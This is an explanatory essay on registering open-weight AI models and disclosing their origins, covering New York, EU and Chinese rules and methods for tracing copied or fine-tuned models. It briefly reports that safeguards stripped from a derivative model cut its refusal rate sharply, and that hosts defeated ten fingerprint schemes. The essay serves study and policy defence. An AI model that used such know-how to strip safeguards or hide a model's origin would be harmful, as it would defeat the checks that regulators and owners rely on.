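Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much danger publication adds. Research summarised in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so an attacker may already have had a similar ability through a hosted service with filters and logs. Publication adds danger by letting the attacker avoid those filters and logs, but the paper finds it unclear how much. Experiments could narrow this down, for instance by measuring how much further novices get with an unrestricted open model than with a hosted one. Other factual questions are whether bans push people into hiding and whether defenders benefit more than attackers. The answers may differ between hacking and biology.

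Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had perfect information. A release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people has an expected loss of 100 lives. Even if everyone agreed on those odds, one person might accept them for a model that improves medical care in dozens of poor countries, while another might refuse any avoidable chance of a million deaths. People also disagree about how much power to trust a government with and whether American security should outweigh a Brazilian hospital's independence.

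Who should bear the burden of proof is also a question of values. The letter's signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which leaves developers free to publish until someone shows harm. Amodei wants developers to test first. While there is little evidence, whichever side has to prove its case will usually lose, so where the burden falls may affect the outcome more than any of the factual questions.

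## The case for registering models and disclosing their origin

Supporters of registration want governments to find out which models exist, who is responsible for them and what their developers built them from, regardless of what governments later restrict. Most of the other policies depend on this information too. In October 2026, for example, the US government made public an order banning the Chinese developer DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. An agency can easily remove DeepSeek's own app, but it probably won't find a renamed derivative of a DeepSeek model in a supplier's product unless the supplier discloses it.

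Registration also requires much less of developers than licensing does. A company files a form and releases its model, and no official has to predict whether the model is dangerous. That makes registration easier to agree on, but registering a model does not make it safer. Most of the benefit depends on what governments and customers do with the information.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They argued that governments needed to see what companies were building before they could regulate it sensibly. Two months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system that would require developers of the most advanced general models to register with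 an independent oversight body.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a limited form of registration. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including who owned and held the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. The reports were not public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Hadfield and three co-authors set out a fuller design in *AI Model Registries* in October 2024. Drawing on registries in other industries, they proposed that developers record each frontier model's architecture, size, training data and computing power, with protection for trade secrets. All of these proposals dealt mainly with a few companies that train enormous models from scratch, and offered much less help with the models that small firms make from someone else's weights.

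### Developers, models and deployments

A registry can list developers, models or deployments (the products and services in which people use a model). If a hospital's chatbot starts giving dangerous advice because of a fault in the underlying model, a list of developers gives the regulator a contact. A list of models could show which others share the same base, and a list of deployments could show which other hospitals use them. But the model and deployment lists wouldn't help much unless their entries named the base model.

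New York registers developers, the European Union (EU) requires notice of models, and China's filing system is mostly about deployments.

| | New York registration | EU notification | Chinese filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | Providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion |
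| What triggers the duty | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York that took more than 10^26 operations to train | Passing 10^25 operations in training, or knowing that the model will pass it | Offering the service to the public in mainland China |
| What the filing records | The company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts | The model, and the information showing that it meets the test | The service and its model, with a security assessment |
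| What the public can see | A list of registered developers | A list of the models | A list of services and their providers |
| Penalty for not filing | $1,000 a day | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Warnings, orders to correct the failure, or suspension of the service |

New York's scheme is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the portal requires a login and that the state's announcement did not name any registered companies.

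New York's registration provision, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), mostly requires information about the company. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, and every developer must name three people who can answer official inquiries. Developers must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if something important changes. They don't have to list their models or what they built them from, although the office in charge may ask for more information.

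The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires every frontier developer, large or small, to publish a report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. But the reports don't have to name a base model, so a developer could comply without disclosing that it had started from another company's weights.

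A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing. Unlike a licensing rule, the registration provision gives officials no ground for turning a company down. The penalty is also small, at $1,000 a day. A year without registering would cost $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for even the smallest company covered. The attorney general might argue that an unregistered developer has also failed to submit a required document. The act allows penalties for that of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general has since announced a unit for AI enforcement.

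The EU's AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model has passed the threshold. A separate rule, more useful for tracing origins, requires providers of general-purpose models, including many below that threshold, to publish a summary of their training material. The Commission's template for the summary has a field for any earlier model that the new one modifies and another for models that generated its synthetic training data. A provider that filled it in honestly would disclose the new model's base model and much of its distillation from other models. The Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules since August 2026.

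Most companies that fine-tune a model don't have to publish a summary, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This spares thousands of small firms a lot of paperwork, but it leaves out most derivatives.

China requires disclosure closer to the customer. Under a 2024 notice from its internet regulator, an app that uses a filed model must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on its product page. This lets users find out which filed model a product uses, even if they don't recognize the product's name. However, a company that retrains someone else's model and files the result as its own may only have to display the new model's name. More than 700 models have already been filed, so a registry of this size is feasible, at least for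 a government with China's control over online services.

The choice of trigger affects which models a registry covers. By the rough estimate given earlier, pretraining Kimi K3, the best-known Chinese open-weight model, took about the amount of compute at which the EU requires notification, but far less than New York's threshold. Kimi K3 would therefore probably be missing from New York's registry even if Moonshot wanted to follow every American rule.

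### The House report on Chinese models

Much of the American case for disclosure now comes from Congress. In April 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China opened a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and then to the delivery company DoorDash in July. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they wanted to know where the models came from, how developers had trained them and how companies were repackaging them.

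The committees released their report on 20 November with a summary, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). According to the House Homeland Security Committee, they had requested documents from all three companies, reviewed internal evaluations, received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. The committees present the companies as examples. In the part of the report that Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) covers, they don't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

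Their most relevant finding is that American companies in many industries already rely on Chinese open-weight models, often without leaving a record that an outsider could follow, because nobody has to sign a contract or pay to download the weights. For example, Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told the committees that it had never paid a Chinese developer, so a search for such payments would have missed all of this use. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer either.

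Figures on downloads and traffic are only partial substitutes. The committees report that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models, but a download may lead to a single experiment or to millions of customer conversations. Traffic on the routing platform OpenRouter is a closer measure of actual use. In August 2026, 60 percent of American traffic there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) relays the committees' warning that such figures could greatly understate use, since they leave out every copy on a private server. They could also overstate the Chinese share of the whole market, because they leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

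The committees' choice of companies supports their point about tracking, perhaps more than they intended. The first letters in House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) acknowledge that Airbnb had already said publicly that it relied on Qwen, and that the press had reported what was inside Cursor's model. At least two of the three cases were therefore public before the investigation began. The committees learned a lot about how these companies used Chinese models, but their method was not designed to find companies that had not disclosed their use of them.

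### "Know What Is Running"

The report makes 12 recommendations, some under the heading "Know What Is Running". Two deal directly with origins. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, one is a standard for recording where a model came from and the other is an "AI bill of materials". Software companies already use bills of materials to list a program's components, so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. An AI version would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins.

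A useful registry entry for a customer-service chatbot might name Qwen as the base model, with its version, and record who fine-tuned it, who compressed it and where it runs. The supplier would have to update the entry whenever it replaced the model, which it can do without a new contract or any visible change to the product.

The report also recommends bans that would be hard to follow without such records. The bans would keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Such bans also give suppliers a reason to hide a Chinese base model, so the penalty for a false entry would probably have to be much harsher than the consequences of an honest one.

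DoorDash shows that a large company can keep good records. It told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. Uren reports that it also checks model files with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash. A hash can therefore confirm that DoorDash has an exact copy of a published model, but a fine-tuned version has a completely different hash, so someone has to record which model it came from.

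### Cursor's Composer 2

Anysphere released Composer 2, its main coding model, under the Cursor brand in March 2026. It had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but didn't mention this in its launch announcement. The origin became public only after an independent developer identified the base model, reportedly by noticing a model name containing "kimi" in Cursor's data traffic. Anysphere could have removed this clue by changing the name.

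Lee Robinson of Cursor then said publicly that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. If so, calling Composer 2 a renamed Kimi would be unfair. But a customer with a rule against Chinese models would still have wanted to know about the base. They couldn't have learned of it from the product, so they could have broken their rule unknowingly.

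New York's registry would not have helped, because the RAISE Act covers only developers that have themselves used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and Composer 2 probably took far fewer. The EU's rules might have helped. If Cursor used three times as much computing as went into the base model, it was well past the one-third threshold and would count as a provider. It would then have had to name Kimi K2.5 in its training summary, if the Commission considers a coding model general-purpose.

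Anysphere has since told the House committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Supporters can point to this as evidence that disclosure changes what companies do. But Anysphere had other reasons too. It now has an in-house alternative because SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of the company in August, according to Mint.

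### What content labels reveal

Several governments already require labels on material made with AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Companies that publish deepfakes, and some that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest, must also disclose this to their audience. These rules help a newspaper reader learn that a photograph is artificial. They don't require the label to identify the model, although people sometimes mistake labelling for a way of tracing models.

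China and California go a little further. Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to put visible labels on much of their AI-generated content, and hidden labels in the file's metadata that give the service provider's name or code. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio from services with more than a million monthly users. It requires a hidden record of the provider, the system's name and version, and the time of creation.

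Even this information identifies only the brand. If a company built an image generator on another developer's weights and sold it under its own name, the hidden record would give the names of the company and its product, but not the base model. California's rule also doesn't cover text, which is all that most language models produce. Someone who runs a model on a private computer can usually avoid the labels by changing the software or deleting the hidden data. Output watermarks, which hide a signal in the content itself, can be harder to remove, but they too identify a base model only if someone designed them to.

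### Absent developers, derivatives and trade secrets

Critics object that a registry lists only developers who choose to comply. Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, raised this objection about foreign developers before the act was finalized. If New Yorkers can use a Chinese model whose developer has no presence in the United States, the state's attorney general has no practical way to obtain the developer's records or collect a penalty. The EU partly addresses this by requiring many foreign providers to appoint a representative inside the EU, but a developer that doesn't care about European customers can ignore that requirement too.

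This objection is weaker for well-known open-weight models. A government can record that K3 exists, who published it and how big it is without Moonshot's permission, and can download the weights and test them itself. It can't easily learn alone how Moonshot trained K3 or who is using it. Governments could get some information about who uses it from companies within their reach. For example, they could require federal suppliers to name every model in their products, whether or not its developer had registered.

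Derivatives are a more serious difficulty. One official spending ten minutes on each of the more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives would need about eight working years, and many more derivatives would appear in that time. An entry for the original model can also be badly misleading about a derivative, because it may describe safeguards that the modified copy no longer has. In the House report's Zhipu example, removing the safeguards cut the model's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

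Requiring disclosure when someone sells a product makes more sense than requiring it when someone uploads a file. The rule would then apply to a company selling a chatbot to hospitals but not to a student posting an experiment online. There are far fewer such products than derivatives, and a seller can usually be identified and has something to lose. But the seller may not know where its model came from, because many uploaded models have no documented parent. One careless contributor can make a product's bill of materials unreliable. Whether anyone can check an entry against the weights depends on how well provenance tests work.

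Disclosure may also hurt a company's competitive position. A company that names its base model tells rivals where to start and gives customers a reason to question paying for something built on a free download. The harm is probably modest for a company like Cursor, because the base model is available to everyone and most of the value is in the later training, which a bill of materials wouldn't have to describe. Information about training data or methods is more sensitive. New York lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe and justify the omission and keep the full version for five years.

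Companies may also lose business because of a label that is a poor guide to actual danger. Uren finds the committees vague about the specific risks of Chinese models, and points out that any AI system could have hidden security problems. If "built on Qwen" frightens customers away from a well-tested product, they may end up with a less secure one. Recording base models in a confidential government registry would avoid this, but customers would know no more than Cursor's did when Composer 2 came out.

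## Can a copied or modified model be traced to its source?

An investigator who can examine the weights of two models can usually tell whether one came from the other. If she can only query the suspect model, she can often narrow its origin to a family of models, but identifying the exact parent is much harder. A host that wants to hide the origin may well succeed.

### The presumption of independence

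Attribution is easiest to reason about as a hypothesis test. The test tries to refute the null hypothesis that the suspect model's developer trained it independently of the original. The p-value is how often a resemblance at least this strong would occur by chance if that hypothesis were true. A p-value of 0.3 gives no reason to doubt the developer, while one in a million is hard to explain by chance. But the p-value isn't the probability that the developer is innocent, which also depends on how common copying is and how many models the investigator checked before finding this one.

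*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs (distillation). This definition suits the search for derivative models, but detecting distillation requires a different kind of evidence.

White-box tests for tracing a model need the suspect model's weights, while black-box tests need only its answers. Some methods also require the owner to have prepared in advance. A fingerprint is any trait that identifies a model, whether it arose naturally in training or was planted by the owner. A watermark is a signal that the owner places in the weights or outputs.

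| | Owner planted nothing | Owner planted a mark before release |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator has both sets of weights | Compare the weights, or how the models process the same text | Look for a secret pattern in the weights |
| Investigator can only send queries | Compare answers, or look for traces of the training order | Ask secret questions, or check for memorised text |

Natural fingerprints matter more for models already in circulation, since nobody can go back and mark the copies.

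### Comparing two sets of weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which computes a number using its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, so unit 7 in one model has no more in common with unit 7 in an independently trained model than with that model's unit 4,000. Fine-tuning adjusts every unit but keeps them in the same order, so unit 7 in a derivative still resembles unit 7 in its parent.

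Zhu and colleagues turn this into a test:

1. Take the rows of weights for one layer of each model.
2. Measure the similarity between every row in the first model and every row in the second. The measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of units that gives the highest total similarity.
4. Check whether the pairing kept the units in order, using the rank correlation r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and d is the gap between a unit's position and its partner's.
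5. Convert r into a p-value and combine the p-values from all the layers.

If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle and r is close to 0. If one is a lightly modified copy of the other, almost every unit pairs with its counterpart and r is close to 1. Even a layer with only 10 units has 3,628,800 possible pairings, so a random pairing would match perfectly about once in 3.6 million tries.

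The p-values are exact regardless of the training data, provided the training method treated all hidden units alike, as the usual methods do. Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. All 69 related pairs got extremely small p-values, often too small for the software to represent. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its original training. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

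Researchers tested whether shared training data could cause a false alarm by training two models on the same text, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points in training with four statistics. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is not unusual for that many comparisons. This is good evidence that similar training doesn't cause false alarms, although the comparison stopped at 18 billion tokens, a small fraction of a full training run.

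Someone can defeat the simple version by reordering the hidden units, which doesn't change what the model does but means the units no longer line up with their counterparts. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which uses the fact that many language models compute two numbers for each hidden unit and multiply them. The test pairs the units of the two models twice, once by each number, and checks whether the two pairings agree. In a derivative they still agree after reordering, because the model breaks unless both numbers move together.

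The second test does not produce an exact p-value, but its output behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs, and the test identified all 69 related pairs. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It could also compare models of different sizes, and showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B were used in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

Neither test shows who copied whom. Two companies that separately fine-tuned Llama 2 would have closely related models, though neither had taken anything from the other. Before accusing a competitor, an owner has to rule out that both models derive from a third, which is easy if that model is public and much harder if it isn't.

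### Similarity scores and a false accusation

Many other methods give a similarity score and treat anything above a fixed threshold as a sign of common origin. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found that this can falsely match many unrelated models. They tested three such methods on 672 unrelated pairs drawn from 56 models. The methods compare models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model reads text. At the usual threshold of 0.5, one method wrongly flagged all the pairs, another 98 percent and the third 71 percent.

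Part of the problem was that the similarity measure behind these methods gives inflated scores when the representations are long and the sample of texts is small. With 200 samples, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976 out of 1. A correction reduced this to 0.001. But seven unrelated models still had an average similarity of 0.69 after the correction, probably because models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways.

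Two methods that compare weights never flagged unrelated models as related, but they missed 6 to 8 percent of the related pairs. Tang and colleagues propose measuring how strongly each layer changes the representation, instead of comparing the representations themselves. Their method made no errors on the same pairs. Even so, zero false alarms in 672 independent trials would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 220, and these trials weren't independent because they reused the same 56 models.

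A misleading similarity score led to a dispute in South Korea. On 1 January 2026, the head of an AI start-up claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean company Upstage, was derived from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. He cited a 96.8 percent similarity between parts of the two models called LayerNorm parameters, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The accusation was serious because Upstage was taking part in a government project that required companies to build their models from scratch.

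LayerNorm parameters rescale the numbers passing through a model. They usually start at 1 and remain positive, so any two sets of them tend to point in roughly the same direction. For two unrelated lists of numbers with average m and standard deviation s, the expected cosine similarity is about:

m² / (m² + s²)

If the numbers average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.18, unrelated lists score about 97 percent. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that Upstage's chief executive made a similar point, calling the resemblance a statistical illusion.

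Upstage held a public session the next day and showed its training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). According to Newsspace (2026), these established that training had started from random weights, and the accuser later apologised. Upstage was able to refute the accusation quickly because it had kept good records and was willing to show them. A small developer that had deleted its checkpoints to save storage would have found this much harder.

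In April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program that compares two models or checks one against 150 reference fingerprints. It combines five measurements of the weights, including the normalisation layers that caused the trouble in Korea. Clubic's *Cisco dévoile un « test ADN » pour modèles d'IA* reports that the kit classified 107 of 111 pairs correctly, and that all four errors were failures to detect a relationship after a model had been drastically restructured. Cisco excluded shared tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) from the score because unrelated developers often use the same one.

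Cisco's open-source toolkit classifies two models as related without examining their weights if their architecture specifications are identical, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). This looks risky because a rule like this could wrongly accuse the K2 Team, which borrowed much of Qwen3's architecture but trained its own weights, if the specifications matched closely enough.

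### Tracing a model through its training order

If a company runs the suspect model on its own servers, the investigator may see only its answers. Comparing two models' answers is an unreliable way to tell whether one was made from the other. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, CodeLlama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of some independently trained models did, even though Meta made CodeLlama from Llama 2.

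Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found better evidence of a model's origin in the order of its training data. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random and can identify a particular training run. A derivative retains a faint trace of that order, which an independent model should not show even if it trained on exactly the same documents.

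The owner takes a sample of training passages and notes when the original model saw each one. She measures how probable the suspect finds each passage, then calculates the rank correlation between probability and position in training. For a small correlation r over n passages, the number of standard deviations from zero is roughly:

z ≈ r × √n

A correlation of 0.05 is too weak to see on a graph of individual passages. But with 10,000 passages, z is 0.05 × √10,000 = 5. An independent model would produce a z that high about 3 times in 10 million. If the correlation were 0.01, the owner would need 250,000 passages for equally strong evidence.

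Kuditipudi and colleagues observed correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. They tested 41 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose training data and order are public, and got p-values of at most 1 in 100 million for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had badly damaged, so hiding their origin had also made them much worse. The researchers also compared the suspect model's probabilities with those of a model known to be independent, to account for some passages being easier to predict than others. This cut the number of queries needed about tenfold.

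The test exposed a mistake in a model's documentation. Pythia's developers had described one model as trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but its behaviour matched the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

The method also works when a service returns only text, because the owner can estimate the probabilities from the answers. It needs more queries if the model has been trained further. For one OLMo model trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the researchers needed 256 million tokens of queries to get a p-value below 1 in 10,000. A provider might notice or block that many queries.

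The bigger obstacle is that the test requires knowing the training order. Moonshot could use it to find a hidden derivative of Kimi K3 if it kept the records, but an American agency would need Moonshot's help. Developers may also be reluctant to reveal their data because of copyright claims or competition. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of the order, such as the positions of Wikipedia articles, so that an outsider can check the result.

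Identifying a model from text it has already written, such as a suspected bot's posts, is even harder. One version of the method needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed only a few hundred, but the owner had to repeat part of the original training several times, and the method stopped working after fairly modest fine-tuning.

### Shared mistakes and likely words

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model came from another by checking whether it gives the same wrong answers, as an examiner might with two students suspected of copying. Right answers are less useful because good students give the same ones anyway. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the method selects 40 that the original model answers wrongly but confidently, whatever order the options are in, preferring those to which an unrelated model rarely gives the same wrong answer. The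 investigator asks the suspect model each question with the options in several orders and counts how often it picks the original's answer. This takes about 38 seconds.

In one example, a derivative of Qwen2.5-7B agreed with its parent on 39 of the 40 four-option questions. An unrelated Qwen model agreed with the parent on 10, about what random guessing would give.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs made from 56 public models. A randomly chosen related pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair 96.7 percent of the time. When they set the threshold so that 1 percent of unrelated pairs were wrongly flagged as related, Stemma identified 87.8 percent of the related pairs. Four earlier methods identified between 7 and 19 percent.

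Much of that gap arose because the researchers often gave the original and the suspect questions in different formats, which made the older methods less accurate. When both got plain text, the best older method caught 81.6 percent and Stemma caught 89.8 percent. Stemma's advantage therefore comes mostly from coping with realistic differences in how companies set up a model, which is still valuable. The false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks, since 1 percent of the 672 unrelated pairs is only about seven pairs.

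*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares models by their predictions of the next word. It gives each model 250 unfinished prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and lists the 20 words or fragments that the model ranks as most likely to come next. The similarity between two models is the number of entries on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged over the prompts. The main version reads these lists from inside the model, shortly before the final layer, but a version that used only the model's five most likely outputs worked about as well.

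They compared 32 models whose histories are documented:

| Relationship between the two models | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.48 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 0.39 |
| Same family, different sizes | 0.38 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 |

Pairs of models that shared training data but no weights scored higher on similarity than pairs of parent models and their derivatives. The top two rows cover only three pairs each, so their order may differ in other samples. But Wu and colleagues also found high similarity between models that different organisations had trained on the same public dataset, even with different architectures. A high score could therefore mean either that a developer copied a model or that it trained on the same data.

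The researchers also tried to find the parents of five models that DeepSeek had made from Qwen and Llama models. Out of 33 candidates, the true parent ranked first in one case and second in the other four. In two of those four, a sibling that the parent's developer had tuned to follow instructions ranked above it. When the researchers removed the true parent from the list, the method still ranked a model from the parent's developer first in all five cases, so the top result can look convincing even when the true parent isn't among the candidates.

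Identifying a model's family is enough for some purposes. An agency that bans all Qwen models doesn't need to know which one a supplier started from. But developers often release different versions under different licences. A company accused of breaking one licence could reply that it had used another model in the family with more permissive terms, and evidence from outputs that identifies only the family wouldn't refute that.

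### Searching a large pool of candidates

An investigator often suspects that a product uses a copied or modified model but doesn't know which model it came from. If she compares it with 50 unrelated models, using a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate for each comparison, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent, assuming the errors are independent.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that judges all the candidate ancestors of a suspect model together. It measures how closely each candidate's answers match the suspect's and tests whether the closest candidate stands out from the rest by more than chance would explain. If it does, the procedure moves that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the others. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out,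 so it can return several ancestors or none. The procedure suits merged models and long chains of fine-tuning because these can have more than one ancestor.

One benchmark for tracing a model's ancestors uses 455 models from Hugging Face. When a model had two true ancestors among 50 candidates, one method returned a list that included both 96 percent of the time and averaged 2.1 models. Methods that evaluated each candidate separately made more false matches as the number of candidates grew.

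The mathematical guarantee is that, with enough prompts, the list should include every true ancestor at least 95 percent of the time. It doesn't limit how many non-ancestors the list also includes. The null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally close to the suspect model, so a candidate trained on the same data as the suspect could stand out without being its parent. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

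Qiu and colleagues suggest that an accused developer could use the same p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score". It averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor in the pool and close to zero for derivatives. A high score is useful supporting evidence, but it shows only that the test didn't find a link, and a weak test would also give high scores to many developers who had infringed.

False alarms are a bigger problem when copying is rare. Suppose a regulator uses Stemma to screen 10,000 models for descent from one original, and 100 of them are real derivatives. At the published rates, it would correctly flag about 88 models and wrongly flag 99, so more than half of the developers it contacted would be innocent. Even if a match required a p-value of 3 in 10 million or lower, a search of all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face would produce about one false match.

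An error rate also applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied resellers that charge for one hosted model but secretly switch to a cheaper one partway through a conversation. The cheaper model tends to imitate the style of the earlier answers, which makes it harder to recognise. In one case, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 0.97 to 0.72. Models that haven't been switched also change their style in long conversations, and tests calibrated on short conversations flagged some of these models every time.

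Tian's solution is to give the genuine model the same conversation, collect several replies and check whether the suspect reply ranks as unusual among them. The test had a false-alarm rate of 5.6 percent and caught 81 percent of substitutions after four checked replies. That is accurate enough to help a customer decide whether to complain, but not to justify a penalty based on one conversation.

### Marks that owners plant

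An owner who plans ahead can make the evidence much more distinctive, commonly by training the model to give a strange answer to a secret question. If a competitor's service gives the same answer, coincidence is very unlikely. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) describes a trade-off in choosing the question. If it is made of rare words, the trained answer tends to survive later training better, but the question also looks odd, so the company running the model may notice it.

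Xu and colleagues have the model memorise 100 ordinary texts, such as news stories, instead of using strange questions. To check a suspect model, the owner compares the probability it gives each original text with the probability it gives slightly reworded versions. A model that has memorised the text gives the original wording a much higher probability. Because some wordings are more natural than others, the owner also makes the comparison on a reference model trained on similar texts but not these ones. On four unmodified models, the method identified 97 to 100 percent of the memorised texts while wrongly flagging at most 5 percent of unseen ones. The method only works if the suspect model's host reveals these probabilities, and many services don't.

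A model's owner can also place a watermark in its weights. In a typical design, the owner chooses a secret set of calculations on the weights and adjusts the model during training until the calculations produce a chosen string of ones and zeros. Anyone with the secret and the suspect's weights can repeat the calculations to check for the string. If each bit were equally likely to be 0 or 1, an unmarked model would match a 64-bit string by chance about once in 18 billion billion tries. Later training may flip some of the bits, so the owner usually has to accept an imperfect match, which makes a chance match a little more likely.

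Recent identifying marks survive ordinary changes to a model fairly well. In tests reported in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), planted fingerprints survived compression of the model, and most survived further fine-tuning on two unrelated datasets.

Owners need a way to prove that they planted a mark, because a dishonest company could search a competitor's model for some odd behaviour and claim to have planted it. They can do this by depositing the secret question and answer with a neutral party before releasing the model. Using a mark in public reveals it to later copiers, who can then remove it, so an owner needs several marks or a court that will keep them confidential.

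### When the host wants to hide the origin

Most of these results come from ordinary fine-tuning and compression by people who weren't trying to hide a model's origin. In September 2025, Nasery, Contente and colleagues defeated ten recently proposed fingerprint schemes while keeping the models useful (*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*). All ten schemes were designed for investigators who can only query the model.

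Later work only partly answers this. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports that, in tests, a planted fingerprint survived attempted erasure better when it was spread over eight parts than over four. Tang and colleagues report that their white-box method withstood an opponent who knew how it worked, as long as the test texts stayed private. That is encouraging for investigators who can get the weights, but it doesn't make the black-box schemes more robust. The evaluation of Stemma assumed that nobody was trying to evade it.

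Evasion causes these tests to miss more copies, but not to flag more innocent developers. A strong match is therefore still good evidence of copying, but the lack of a match is weak evidence of innocence if the host may have tried to evade the test. If a government punished the company behind every matching model and cleared the rest, it would mostly catch careless companies.

### What a court or regulator would need

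US federal judges consider the known or potential error rate of scientific evidence, among other factors, when deciding whether to admit it, following the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. A similarity score of 96.8 percent doesn't provide that rate. An expert would have to show how often unrelated models reach the same score, including models with the same architecture and much of the same training data. The expert would also have to report how many candidates and tests were tried, because trying enough of them will eventually produce a high score.

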